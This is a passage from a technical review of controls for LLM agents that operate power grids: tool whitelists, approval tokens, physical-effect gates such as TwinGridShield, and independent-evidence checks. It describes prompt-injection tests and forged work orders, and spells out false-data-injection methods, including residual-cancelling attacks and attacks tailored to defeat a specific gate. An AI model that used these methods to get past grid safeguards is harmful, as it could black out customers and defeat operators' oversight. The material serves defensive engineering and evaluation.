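The nine calls that got through without the whitelist did no harm because the tools they named did not exist. To check that the whitelist mattered, the team added a real but harmless tool that the agent was not supposed to use. The tool ran with the whitelist off, but the full system blocked it.

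Each control did a separate job. Removing the schema check, for example, caused no unapproved actions. A utility therefore cannot drop one control and expect the others to make up for it.

The team also switched off the summaries and the final check of the answer, which are the two controls on numbers. With both off, 9 of 132 answers contained numbers that the results did not support. With only the summaries off, no answer contained unsupported numbers, but the final check withheld 60 of the model's 132 draft answers.

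### How far the evidence goes

The 1,416 clean runs are good evidence that the layer works as designed, but weaker evidence of safety than their number might suggest. They would put the rules' true success rate above 99.79% with 95% confidence only if they were independent, and they were not. Only 87 of the 118 requests had distinct wording, and the team repeated each task several times. A fixed program also normally treats the same call the same way every time. The variety of inputs matters more than the number of runs, because a fault would most likely appear on an unusual input.

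The layer had little to stop in many of those runs. In the main test, the model proposed a forbidden tool only 15 times, and 75 runs required approval. The corresponding lower bound for the approval rule is about 96%, which would be far too low for switching if it were the only evidence.

The gated tools were the outage simulation and two tools that start forecasts. None could switch grid equipment, so an unapproved call would only have wasted some computing time. The same checks could guard a breaker, but the study contains no case in which a mistake would have damaged equipment or cut off customers, so it could not test whether the rules allow harmful commands.

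Only 14 of the 118 tasks were adversarial, and only one of these tested indirect injection. The attacks were fixed in advance, and fixed attacks have been a poor test of defences that rely on the model's judgement. This is less of a problem for a whitelist, because an attack's wording cannot change which calls are allowed, but it is more of a problem for the complete system, because an adaptive attacker would look for a harmful call that the rules permit. The attacks included reusing a spent token, but none tried to change the arguments under a fresh one, as in the line 21 example.

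The four models were small, with 12 to 35 billion parameters, though a utility that hosts its own model might well choose one of this size. Larger models would probably complete more tasks. They might also be better at finding ways around the layer, such as a second route to the database, but the study did not test this.

Mylonas and colleagues assume that the layer is sound and that the attacker cannot tamper with it. They conclude that the architecture guarantees the four rules regardless of the model. This is convincing as long as the assumption holds, but an intruder who took over the layer's server or an operator's dashboard session could approve anything. The layer therefore needs at least as much protection as the switching server, and the agent must have no other way to reach the tools. As a next step, the team suggests formally verifying the layer, which means proving mathematically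 that it follows its rules.

### When a permitted call does harm

In the 590 runs, the model made 11 errors in choosing tools or arguments on ordinary tasks, and the layer permitted all of them. In three, the model ran a power-flow simulation for the wrong hour, and in five it retrieved a similar but wrong series, such as the generation forecast in place of the load forecast. The layer prints the source and time beside each result, so an attentive operator could notice the error, but one who trusted the answer might plan for the wrong evening peak.

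A whitelist is even weaker when an argument determines who or what a call affects. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a payment tool. A whitelist that allows `send_money` still lets the model enter any recipient. The same applies to `open_line`, where the only decision is which line to open.

Before the agent reads any untrusted text, ToolFence sets where each sensitive argument may come from. The system can fix the value in advance or require the agent to copy it from a named field in a particular tool's result. The agent can freely choose only harmless arguments. For a relay reset, the system could require the relay's number to come from the work order's relay field. A false step elsewhere in the work order could then not change the number, but if an attacker had altered the relay field itself, the system would accept the wrong number.

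Even a command with the correct arguments can be dangerous at the wrong moment, as opening L-214 was after the storm. No list of permitted tools or values can determine whether a command is safe, because that depends on the power flows at the time, which only a physical calculation can establish.

Stricter rules can also block commands that are needed. If an agent may switch breakers only in the northern region, the layer will refuse an urgent command for one just across the boundary. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore argues that developers should measure wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users, as well as blocked attacks. The Greek study reports the delay but provides little information on wrongful refusals or the burden on users, because a program approved the calls automatically and no operator had to work with the system under pressure.

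### Limits for each device

Another option is to attach the limits to each piece of equipment. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) proposes this for devices with very small processors, such as lamps and sensors. Each device has a manifest, a file that lists its commands with the permitted range and unit of every argument. A program called the Bridge checks each call against the manifest and forwards only valid calls.

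The published example is a smart lamp. An invented entry for a chlorine pump at a waterworks might look like this:

```yaml
name: set_chlorine_dose
params:
  dose: { type: float, unit: mg/L, range: [0.5, 3.0] }
capability: chlorine.write
dry_run: true
```

The Bridge rejects the call if an agent requests 20 milligrams per litre or if the agent's session token lacks the `chlorine.write` permission. Stating the unit makes confusion less likely, for example between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The last line allows a dry run, in which the device predicts the result of a command without carrying it out.

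Yang tested the design with a lamp that had three commands: set the brightness, set a text label and reboot. Five models produced 675 calls in response to adversarial prompts. The Bridge rejected all 138 unauthorized reboot calls, while ordinary MCP checks rejected none. It also rejected 78% of the calls produced by prompt injection, compared with 1% for MCP. The Bridge's checks added no measurable delay.

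The 78% figure mostly measures whether the Bridge could keep unwanted text out of the lamp's label. In 153 of the 160 injection calls, the model had copied the attacker's text into the label, and the Bridge caught 118 of these because the text was too long or contained forbidden characters. The other seven calls were attempts to reboot, and the Bridge caught them all. Yang had added the limits on text after an earlier version did badly. With those limits, the Bridge rejected only 50% of the injections in a smaller set of 295 calls, so the rate clearly depends on the mix of calls.

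Range checks caught numerical errors in only 11% of the calls from out-of-range prompts and 6% of those from prompts designed to confuse units, because the models had usually corrected the number themselves. When asked to set a lamp's brightness to 200, for example, they mostly sent 100. This is harmless for a lamp, but with a pump it could turn an absurd request into a maximum dose that passes every check.

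The protocol's permissions are looser than the Greek system's approval tokens. A session token that includes `chlorine.write` allows any dose within the range, any number of times, until it expires. The token is not tied to a particular command or value, which Yang lists as an open problem. The device also normally accepts any message it receives, on the assumption that the Bridge has checked it. An intruder who can send messages directly to the device therefore avoids the checks, unless the installer has turned on optional message signing.

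Limiting the range of values an agent may set can prevent the most extreme mistakes with adjustable equipment, such as pumps, batteries and generators. It adds almost no protection for a breaker, which can only open or close, because both commands are always within range, even when one would black out a town.

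## Checking the physical effect of a command before it is sent

Opening a breaker can overload a line elsewhere. A utility can check for this with a physical gate, which applies each proposed command to a model of the grid, calculates the new power flows and sends the command to the equipment only if the flows stay within limits.

### The argument for a physical gate

The case for such a gate has three premises and a conclusion:

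1. A manipulated agent may propose any well-formed command.
2. The harm lies in the command's physical effect, not in the text that caused it.
3. Software can calculate that effect before the command goes out.
4. Therefore, a gate that blocks every unsafe effect protects the grid, whatever anyone has told the agent.

The first premise is deliberately pessimistic. Rafy, whose TwinGridShield is a gate of this kind, assumes that prompt injection can produce any valid command. The gate therefore does not have to predict what an attacker will write, but it must be able to simulate every command the agent may send. TwinGridShield accepts only four commands: change a generator's output, open a line, cut a share of the load at a bus, or do nothing. It cannot simulate a change to a relay's settings, so such a command would need another check.

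The second premise holds only if every harm worth preventing shows up in the quantities the gate checks. Overloads and blackouts do, but a manipulated agent could also run an expensive generator for its owner's profit, or send an outsider a copy of the network model, without overloading anything. Rafy acknowledges that a check on consequences does not protect confidential data or establish whether the operator's aim is legitimate.

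The third premise is the weakest point in practice. It holds only if the model is accurate, the picture of the grid is up to date and the calculation finishes in time. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that no command can reach the equipment by another route. The governance layer for the Greek grid relied on the same assumption.

Checking a command's physical effect is attractive because an attacker can rephrase an instruction until it gets past a filter, but the phrasing doesn't change where the power flows. The protection is still limited. A gate would have blocked the false opening of L-214 after the storm, but on a normal day it would have released the same command and let the attacker operate a breaker.

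### DC power flow

On an alternating-current (AC) grid, the voltage at each bus rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second. Buses can peak at different times, and engineers express the difference as an angle. Active power, the part that does useful work, flows mainly from buses that peak earlier to buses that peak later. The full AC equations also include the size of each voltage, the resistance of the lines and reactive power. They are nonlinear, so software has to solve them by starting from a guess and improving it step by step.

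DC power flow is a shortcut that makes three simplifications. It sets every voltage to its design value, ignores the lines' resistance and assumes that the angles between connected buses are small. The flow on a line from bus i to bus j then depends only on the difference between their angles:

```text
flow = b × (angle at i − angle at j)
```

Here b is a fixed number for how readily the line carries power. The flows into and out of each bus must also balance. Together these conditions form a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve in one step. Despite its name, the method does not involve direct current.

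*Error Accumulation using Linearized Models for Aggregating Flexibility in Distribution Systems* (2025) states that the approximation is accurate for high-voltage transmission but less suitable for low-voltage distribution, where resistance matters more. It also becomes less accurate as a grid approaches its limits, because the angles grow, as *Lecture Notes on Optimal Power Flow (OPF)* (2018) explains. Angle differences usually stay below 30 degrees, according to *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (2019). At 30 degrees, the small-angle simplification is off by about 5%. That may be good enough for a planning study, but a gate is most useful for commands that bring the grid close to a limit, where the approximation is least reliable.

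### TwinGridShield's release rule

TwinGridShield releases a command only if it passes two tests. The command must fit the schema, and the state that the DC model predicts after the command must lie in the safe set. A state is in the safe set if it meets four conditions:

- the network is still connected and the equations have a solution
- the flow on every line is within the line's rating
- every generator is between its minimum and maximum output
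- the load cut, both in total and for critical customers, is within a fixed budget

If a command fails the check, the gate sends nothing to the equipment. It returns a list of the limits the command would have broken and passes the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller. The agent has no credentials for the equipment.

Rafy's Proposition 1 states what the rule guarantees. It rests on three assumptions:

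1. Every request to the equipment passes through the gate.
2. The equipment carries out only commands that the gate has released.
3. The model exactly predicts every quantity that the safe set uses.

Under these assumptions, no released command takes the grid outside the safe set, because the gate releases a command only if the predicted state is safe, and the real state equals the predicted one by assumption 3. Assumptions 1 and 2 ensure that no command can bypass the gate.

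A utility can enforce and test the two assumptions about access, but a DC model cannot predict flows exactly because it ignores losses and sets every voltage to a value that real voltages only approximate. The proposition therefore never strictly applies to a real grid. A weaker version would be more useful. If the model's error on each line never exceeds 5 megawatts, a gate that keeps every predicted flow at least 5 megawatts below the line's rating still prevents overloads. The utility would then have to establish how large the error can get, which is an engineering problem it can work on.

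### An example with three lines

Three identical parallel lines carry 120 megawatts between two substations, so each carries 40. In the gate's model, each line is rated at 65 megawatts.

Suppose an agent proposes to open one line. The model predicts 60 megawatts on each of the other two, which is below the 65-megawatt limit, so the gate releases the command. If the agent instead proposes to open two lines, the model predicts all 120 megawatts on the last one, and the gate blocks the command. In both cases, the result is the same whether the proposal came from a genuine work order, a forged one or a mistake by the agent.

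Now suppose the ratings in the model are out of date and each line can carry only 52 megawatts, 20% less. The gate makes the same calculation and again approves opening one line, but this time the command overloads both remaining lines by about 15%. The gate has followed its rule correctly and would record the command as safe.

A safety margin would help. If the gate allowed flows only up to 80% of the listed 65-megawatt rating, its limit would be 52 megawatts and it would block the command. But it would also block the command if the listed rating were correct, and a crew might be unable to start necessary maintenance.

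### The 14-bus experiment

Rafy also tested the gate in the 14-bus simulation. Of the 421 unsafe commands proposed in 500 attacked trials, a text filter let through 210, a schema check alone let through all 421, and TwinGridShield let through none. TwinGridShield also blocked no safe commands in these trials or in another 500 without an attack.

Across 1,000 trials, the gate rejected 461 commands. Half were line openings, and the rest changed a generator's output or cut load. Most of the rejected commands would have overloaded a line, and 66 would have cut off part of the network. The check took a median of 0.18 milliseconds, but the network was very small.

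Rafy used a random source in place of a language model and set it to choose an unsafe command with a probability of 84% under attack and 6% otherwise. The 421 unsafe proposals therefore don't measure how easily anyone could mislead a real agent. This matters little for the gate, which would treat the same command the same way wherever it came from.

The more serious limitation is that Rafy used the same DC model, with the same ratings and limits, first to label each command as safe or unsafe and then to check it for the gate, so a correct program has to score zero on the test. As Rafy states, the result shows that the software follows its own rule, but it is not evidence that the released commands would be safe on a real grid. Rafy also invented the line ratings for the experiment, setting each at 35% above the line's normal flow, with a minimum of 25 megawatts.

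### When the gate's model is wrong

Rafy therefore ran a second experiment in which the gate kept its original model while the simulated grid differed from it. In one version, the real load at each bus differed at random from the measured load. In the other, every line's real rating was lower than the rating in the model. The table shows the share of truly unsafe commands that the gate released.

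| Maximum load error, or shortfall in ratings | Wrong loads | Ratings too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Wrong ratings did much more damage than wrong loads because the rating errors all went in the same direction, while load errors at different buses partly cancelled out. A shared error in ratings is quite plausible, since overhead lines can safely carry less on a hot, still day, and the same heatwave affects every line in a region. The test did not cover ratings that are too low, which would make the gate block safe commands.

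These percentages depend on which commands the random source proposed, so a utility can't treat them as failure rates for its own grid. A gate would miss fewer unsafe commands if most of them far exceeded the limits, and more if an attacker chose commands just above the true limit.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* tests a different kind of gate on a simulated distribution network with 123 buses and 26 solar installations. The operator has limited the output of the installations, and a request asks to lift the limit for a few of them. Too much solar output pushes the voltage above 1.05 times its design value. The gate uses the full AC equations, so it can predict this. The study introduced ordinary errors into the utility's records and measured how often the gate approved unsafe requests, with and without the usual statistical tests for measurements that do not fit the model:

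| Error in the records | Unsafe requests approved, no data tests | With data tests |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a switch | 44% | 0% |
| Solar unit listed on the wrong phase | 43% | 42% |
| Impedance of a line | 24% | 24% |
| Setting of a voltage regulator | 19% | 14% |
| Voltage control of a solar unit listed as on when it is off | 12% | 12% |
| Status of a small capacitor bank | 0% | 0% |

A phase is one of the three conductors that carry alternating current, and a small solar unit typically connects to only one. If the records list the wrong phase, the model predicts the voltage rise on the wrong conductor. The data tests rarely detected this error, because one small unit has little effect on the overall fit. They did detect the wrong switch position, but the gate then rejected every safe request as well, and would have kept doing so until someone corrected the records.

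The study used requests chosen to be close to the limit, so the percentages overstate how often a gate would fail on an average request. With correct records and the data tests turned on, the gate approved 3% of the unsafe requests and rejected 3% of the safe ones.

Lowering the voltage limit by 0.5% as a safety margin reduced the approvals with a wrong phase label from 42% to 13%, but the gate then rejected 51% of safe requests even when the records were correct. A 1% margin blocked every unsafe request caused by a record error, but it also blocked every safe request. The gate would reject a smaller share of safe requests on an ordinary day, when fewer requests are borderline. Still, correcting the records seems better than adding a large margin, since a margin also restricts the grid where the records are right.

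### Shields and backup controllers

Engineers put simple, trusted checks around complicated controllers long before language models existed. In the Simplex architecture, an untrusted controller runs the equipment, a decision module watches it, and a simpler safety controller takes over when the system is about to break a safety rule. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) adapted the design to protect equipment from a controller infected with malware such as Stuxnet, which had damaged industrial motors by changing their speed. They moved the decision module and safety controller onto separate hardware that the malware could not reach, and built a prototype that balanced an inverted pendulum.

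The untrusted controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 in May 2016. The collision-avoidance system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up. The article also warns that a safety guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real system differs significantly from the model. One remedy it gives is to use a model that includes the uncertainty.

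Shielding applies the idea to software that learns by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two kinds of shield. One gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other corrects an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it. TwinGridShield also acts after the choice, but it blocks unsafe actions without correcting them.

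*Runtime Semantic Security Analysis to Detect and Mitigate Control-Related Attacks* (Lin, Slagell and colleagues, 2016) describes something close to a physical gate for power grids, built years before anyone connected a language model to one. The software reads SCADA commands from the network and calculates their consequences with an AC power flow. On a model with 2,736 buses, it needed about 200 milliseconds, with 0.78% false alarms and 0.01% missed attacks. It was meant to detect intruders who alter commands on their way to a substation. It responds differently from TwinGridShield, using the relays' existing ability to reclose a line shortly after it opens. Its speed suggests that a utility can get an answer in time without resorting to the DC approximation.

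Despite this history, few grid agents have an explicit gate. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* classifies the checks in GridMind and X-GridAgent as implicit, and those in Grid-Agent as partial.

TwinGridShield differs most from Simplex in what happens after a command fails the check. Simplex has a second controller that can steer the system to safety, while TwinGridShield does nothing except call for help. Doing nothing is reasonable when the grid is healthy but can be dangerous in an emergency.

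Its release rule may even block commands that would help. Suppose two lines rated at 65 megawatts carry 75 each, and the agent proposes to cut 10 megawatts of load as a first step. The flows would fall to 70, still outside the safe set, so the gate would block the command and the agent would have to propose the whole remedy in one step. A better rule for emergencies might release any command that reduces every existing overload without creating a new one, though Rafy has not tested this.

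Some gates adjust a command instead of refusing it. The one in *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026) runs an AC power flow on a simulated 33-bus network and scales back the proposed power injections until voltages and flows are within limits. This works for solar output or battery charging, but not for switching, because a breaker is either open or closed. For switching, a utility would need a backup controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that engineers need not prove the backup safe in advance if software checks its commands while it runs. A utility could therefore consider using its existing optimal power flow program as the backup.

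### What one steady-state check misses

A state can be unsafe even if it breaks no rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour but has not hit anything yet. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. TwinGridShield checks only whether the next state breaks a limit.

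TwinGridShield's safe set does not include the N-1 rule, which grid operators use to plan for the loss of any single component. Before the command, the grid could have survived the loss of any one of the three lines. After the gate lets the agent open one, the other two carry 60 megawatts each. If a fault then takes out one of them, the last line has to carry 120 megawatts, but it is rated for only 65.

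A similar omission preceded a major European disturbance on 4 November 2006. The German operator E.ON Netz switched off a high-voltage line without an N-1 analysis because it judged from experience that the grid would remain secure, according to slides from EPRG (2024), an energy research group at Cambridge. Later analysis showed that the grid was not secure. About half an hour later, staff connected two parts of a substation to reduce the current on another, heavily loaded line. They had not simulated this either, and the current rose. Many lines tripped, and the European grid split into three areas, according to the regulators' group ERGEG.

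A simulation would probably have shown that connecting the substation would make matters worse, which supports calculating effects first. But TwinGridShield's rule might well have released the original switching command, because the grid held for half an hour afterwards. UCTE's *Interim Report* (2006) also notes that E.ON Netz had given no specific attention to the different protection settings at the two ends of the heavily loaded line. A gate that stores one rating per line could also fail to account for this difference.

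A DC gate cannot detect voltage problems because its model sets every voltage to 1.0 per unit. Opening a line may leave every flow within its rating while the voltage at the far end drops below 0.95. *Revisiting Deep AC-OPF* (2025) found that the DC method predicts voltage poorly. On a distribution network with a lot of solar power, a DC gate would miss high voltage, which is often the main concern. An AC gate can catch these problems because it calculates the voltage at each point in the network.

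Even an AC gate normally calculates only the state in which the grid settles. It leaves out the period just after a line opens, when generators speed up or slow down before reaching a new balance. Lin, Kalbarczyk and Iyer, in *Impact of Malicious SCADA Commands on Power Grids' Dynamic Responses*, simulated the loss of four of a test network's 120 lines. The power-flow calculation showed no overloads, yet some generators' frequency reached 62 hertz, far outside the usual band of 59.5 to 60.5. At that point, protective equipment could disconnect generators from the grid.

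On a smaller network, the team tested random combinations of up to four line outages that did not split the network, and none made the system unstable. They also found that a simplified dynamic model could quickly identify the most disruptive combinations, while accurate simulation may be too slow to run before each command. A gate could use the simplified model to decide which commands need a detailed study, and hold those commands until the study is finished.

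TwinGridShield also checks each command against a single snapshot of the grid. Suppose two agents each propose to open a different one of the three lines within the same second. The gate tests both commands against a snapshot in which all three lines are in service. Both pass, because each command alone is predicted to leave 60 megawatts on each remaining line, but together they leave one line carrying 120. To prevent this, the gate would have to check commands one at a time and add each released command to its model before checking the next. That would still not catch the substation sequence that opens line A before closing line C, because every step stays within the ratings and only the N-1 margin is lost.

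The snapshot may also be stale. If a crew has taken one of the three lines out of service but the model still shows it as connected, the model will show 40 megawatts on each line while the two still in service carry 60 each. The gate approves opening one of those two, and the last line gets all 120. Rafy suggests checking how fresh the measurements are. A gate could also compare measured flows with the model before releasing each command, since a reading of 60 where the model shows 40 would reveal an error. This is a good test for outdated records if the meter readings are accurate, but an attacker who can falsify the readings could make them match the model.

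## When the agent and its safety check share false measurements

A physical gate needs data on the state of the grid to calculate what a command would do. It usually takes this data from the same state estimate and network records that the agent reads. If the data is wrong, an agent that nobody has manipulated can propose a harmful command and the gate can approve it. *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, a paper by Qianxue Xia of the University of Arkansas, calls this a shared-evidence failure.

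A shared-evidence failure occurs when corrupted data causes a gate to approve a request that will push the real grid outside its limits. The corruption may be in live measurements or in the utility's records, and it may come from an attack or a clerical mistake. Because the gate relies on the same false data as the agent, its approval adds no assurance.

A check that compares agents' claims with measurements addresses a different problem. In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) built one for a team of agents that forecast, estimate the grid's state and issue commands. In one simulation, the commanding agent made a unit or scale error that raised a voltage to 1.067 times its design value, although every measurement was correct. With the check, the voltage reached only 1.043 times its design value. Because the check relies on measurements, it would presumably help much less if they were false.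 It also missed most messages that were out of date but consistent with one another.

### False readings that fit together

State estimation can catch a bad reading by checking it against related readings. Suppose one meter shows 100 megawatts arriving at a substation and two others show 60 and 40 leaving. If an intruder changes the 60 to 80, more power seems to leave than arrive, and the software can flag the error. If the intruder also changes the 100 to 120, the readings balance again. On a real network, the false 120 would also have to agree with the meter at the other end of the line, so the intruder has to alter a group of readings together, which is called false data injection.

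Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can find such a group when the network equations are linear, as in DC power flow. The readings z depend on the true state x through a matrix H, which describes the network, plus small meter errors e:

```text
z = Hx + e
```

The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the part of the readings that the estimate cannot explain, and raises an alarm if the residual is too large. An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by c adds Hc to the readings. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is:

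```text
(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂
```

The residual has not changed, so no test based on it can detect the attack, however strict the threshold.

The attacker must know how the network is currently connected and control the right meters. Liu and colleagues consider both difficult because utilities protect their control centres and substations. But the attacker may not need many meters. On a test network with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, controlling ten was enough in most cases to set one chosen part of the estimate to a chosen value.

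Control centres typically use nonlinear AC equations, so the cancellation is only approximate. Teixeira, Dán and colleagues therefore tested the attack on real energy management software running a virtual 27-bus network in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (2010). They targeted the measured flow on a line, nominally 260 megawatts. When they falsified only that reading, the software detected and removed it once the error exceeded about 30 megawatts. When they altered seven readings together, an error of 150 megawatts raised no bad-data alarm. At 200 megawatts, the estimator no longer found a solution.

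The false data raised the number of software warnings about possible outages from 2 to 27 as the error grew to 150 megawatts. An agent that treated those warnings as real might cut load or switch lines to fix overloads that did not exist.

Better statistical tests are unlikely to solve the problem. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) argues that every residual-based test, including machine-learning versions, measures how far the readings are from a physically possible state of the grid, so false readings that describe a possible state pass all of them. Xiao and Weng also generated such readings from historical data without a detailed model of the network, so keeping the network's layout secret may offer less protection than Liu and colleagues assumed. Their argument about residual-based tests does not cover tests that look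 for implausible changes over time.

### Why solar telemetry can mislead the estimate

Transmission networks have many more meters than the state estimate needs. Distribution networks have far fewer, so the estimator fills the gaps with load forecasts, which in Xia's simulation had a typical error of 30%. A solar installation's own report of its output and voltage is much more precise, so the estimator gives it a lot of weight. Often there is no other accurate reading nearby to check it against.

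Engineers call a reading critical if the estimate depends on it completely. *Measurement placement in electric power transmission and distribution grids* (2021) explains that an estimator cannot tell whether a critical reading is bad. Solar telemetry is nearly critical. For the median solar installation in Xia's model, 99% of any change in reported active power passed into the estimate. If the installation reports 100 kilowatts too much, the estimated output rises by 99 kilowatts, leaving a residual of only 1 kilowatt to reveal the error. The same error in a typical load forecast would leave 6.5 kilowatts.

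*False Data Injection Threats in Active Distribution Systems*, a 2021 survey, describes a coordinated attack on two small test feeders that barely changed the largest normalised residual, a standard measure of bad data, whereas a simple attack raised it above the alarm threshold.

Much of this telemetry reaches the utility through inverter manufacturers' cloud services or through aggregators, companies that manage many small installations. The security company Forescout (2025) found 46 vulnerabilities in the products of three large manufacturers, and some of these flaws let outsiders take over inverters. The manufacturers have since fixed them.

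Intruders have also reached this kind of equipment. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes an attack on at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025. The attackers used default passwords to get into the units that link the farms to the grid operator, then disabled those units. The farms kept generating, but the operator lost contact with them. CERT Polska describes the attacks as purely destructive, so this was not false data injection, but attackers with that much access might have been able to send false readings instead.

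### An example at the voltage limit

Suppose voltage on a feeder may not exceed 1.05 times its design value. The utility has limited the output of several solar installations, and their operators ask to export more. Granting the request would raise the voltage at the most exposed point by 0.010 of the design value. The true voltage there is 1.045, but falsified telemetry has lowered the estimate to 1.036.

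| Source of the starting voltage | Starting voltage | Predicted rise | Predicted result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State estimate | 1.036 | 0.010 | 1.046 | Approve |
| Independent meter | 1.045 | 0.010 | 1.055 | Reject |

An agent that checks its proposal against the state estimate will conclude that the proposal is safe, and a gate that uses the same estimate will reach the same result. A more accurate power-flow calculation would not help, because the error is in the voltage the calculation starts from.

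Xia's independent-evidence gate adds the calculation in the second row. The gate first runs a conventional check on the state estimate. If the request passes, the gate reads four customers' smart meters, which send their data over a separate channel, and adds the predicted rise to each reading. It rejects the request if any result exceeds 1.05. Xia calls this an anchored check.

An alarm that sounds when the meters and the estimate differ could miss a small attack. A smart meter in the study typically has an error of about 0.3%, so an attacker can hide a small shift within it. Suppose the true voltage is 1.042, the false estimate is 1.039, and the request would raise the voltage by 0.010. The 0.003 gap between the meter and the estimate looks like ordinary meter error, but a check that uses the estimate would predict 1.049 and approve the request, and the voltage would actually reach 1.052,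 above the limit. The anchored check adds the rise to the meter reading of 1.042 and rejects the request. If the meter read 0.003 too low, the anchored check would also approve the request, but the violation could not exceed the combined errors in the meter and the predicted rise.

The gate selects the meters where it predicts the largest voltage rise, rather than those with the highest estimated voltage, because an attacker who controls the estimate can make the most exposed point look safe. The gate can also grant a quarter or half of the request as a trial and compare the measured change with the prediction, which can reveal errors in the network model.

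### Results on the 123-bus feeder

Xia tested the gates using two models of the same feeder. One was hidden and stood in for the real grid, and the gates used the other, which was built from the operator's records. This avoids the main weakness of Rafy's first experiment, which used the same model to label commands and to check them.

The 1,654 cases include clean data, attacks and errors in the records. In each case, two to five solar installations ask to export more power. Xia sized each request so that the highest true voltage would be between 1.04 and 1.0495 if the request was safe, or between 1.0505 and 1.065 if it was unsafe. The attacker knows the operator's model and can falsify all solar telemetry, but cannot alter the smart meters or the utility's own SCADA measurements.

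| Check | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected, clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional gate: AC power flow and bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| Conventional gate, voltage limit lowered by 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| Conventional gate, voltage limit lowered by 1% | 22% | 100% |
| Anchored check using solar telemetry read again | 82% | 18% |
| Smart meters compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
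| Anchored check using smart meters | 3.2% | 21% |
| Anchored check using smart meters, plus a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

Without the attack, the conventional gate would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests in the first row. The bad-data tests barely reacted to the attack. One of their statistics typically had to rise by about 30 to trigger an alarm, but the attack raised it by a median of 0.9.

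Rereading the solar telemetry helped little because the attacker could repeat the false values. Smart meter readings made a large difference only when the gate used them as the starting voltage. The trial step added almost nothing against this attack because the attack leaves the network model largely correct.

Every safe request in the test was within 1% of the voltage limit, so the false rejection rate doesn't apply to all requests. The anchored check rejected 56% of the safe requests within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those furthest from it. A utility could therefore reserve the gate for requests that would bring the voltage close to the limit. Adding meters reduces unsafe approvals but increases false rejections. When the number of meters rose from one to sixteen, the share of unsafe requests that the complete gate approved fell from 19% to 0.2%, while its false rejection rate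 rose from 11% to 37%.

### The same readings inside the estimator

A utility might prefer to feed the smart-meter readings into its state estimator and leave the gate unchanged. Xia compared the two approaches using the same four meters, with both set to reject about 10% of safe requests in a separate set of cases. Under attack, the gate with the improved estimate approved 31.9% of unsafe requests, while the anchored check approved 8.4%. The anchored check's rate is higher than 3.2% mainly because it was set to allow more risk in order to reject fewer safe requests.

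The estimator did worse because it combines the four meter readings with all the others. The false solar readings are rated about as accurate as the meter readings, and there are more of them. In the median case, the smart meters removed only 16% of the shift the attacker had caused. In the earlier example, this would move the estimate from 1.036 to about 1.037, and the request would still pass at 1.047. The anchored check, by contrast, does not use the solar readings to set the starting voltage.

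The estimator did much better when Xia set it to give all solar telemetry very little weight. It then approved 10.4%, which is not clearly different from the anchored check's rate. But the utility would have to know in advance which channel to distrust. When the attacker controlled only the telemetry of the installations making the request, this version of the estimator did better than the anchored check because it could use the true readings from the other installations. An anchored check is easier to audit, since each meter requires only one addition and one comparison, but it is not always more accurate.

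### Attacks designed for the gate

The 3.1% result is for an attack designed to fool the conventional gate. Xia also tested attacks chosen separately for each gate by an attacker who knew the gate's rules but not what the smart meters would read. Under the attack chosen for it, the independent-evidence gate approved 87% of 143 new unsafe requests.

The weakness was in how the gate predicted the voltage rise. It added the requested increase to each installation's reported output and capped the total at the installation's maximum. Suppose an installation with a 500-kilowatt maximum is limited to 100, and the request is for 300 more. The attacker reports that it is already producing 400. The gate therefore predicts an increase of only 100 kilowatts, which would raise the voltage by about 0.003 instead of 0.010. Added to the true starting voltage of 1.045, this gives 1.048, and the request passes.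 A trial step of a quarter of the request, or 75 kilowatts, is below the 100-kilowatt cap created by the false report, so the voltage changes as predicted and the trial doesn't expose the attack.

The repair was to calculate the increase from the limits that the operator had set, not from the output that the installations reported. In the example, the operator knows that the limit would go from 100 to 400 kilowatts, whatever the telemetry shows. The table gives the share of unsafe requests approved when the attacker targets each check:

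| Check | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Independent-evidence gate | 87% | 20% |
| Smart meters inside the estimator | 98% | 78% |
| Smart meters inside the estimator, solar telemetry given little weight | 98% | 36% |

After the repair, the attacker could still reduce the predicted rise by exploiting nonlinear behaviour in the model, such as the points at which inverters start to regulate voltage. Xia had expected at least 90% of these attacks to change the rise by no more than 0.2%, but only 71% stayed within that range. Most of the requests that still got through caused small violations. The gate approved 1.7% of the requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%.

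For a utility that expects a knowledgeable attacker, 20% is a better guide than 3.1%. The rate could be higher still, because the attacker chose from a fixed set of 18 candidates for each case. A dependence can also easily go unnoticed, as it did in the first version of the gate, which Xia had designed specifically to avoid relying on solar telemetry.

### Wrong phase labels

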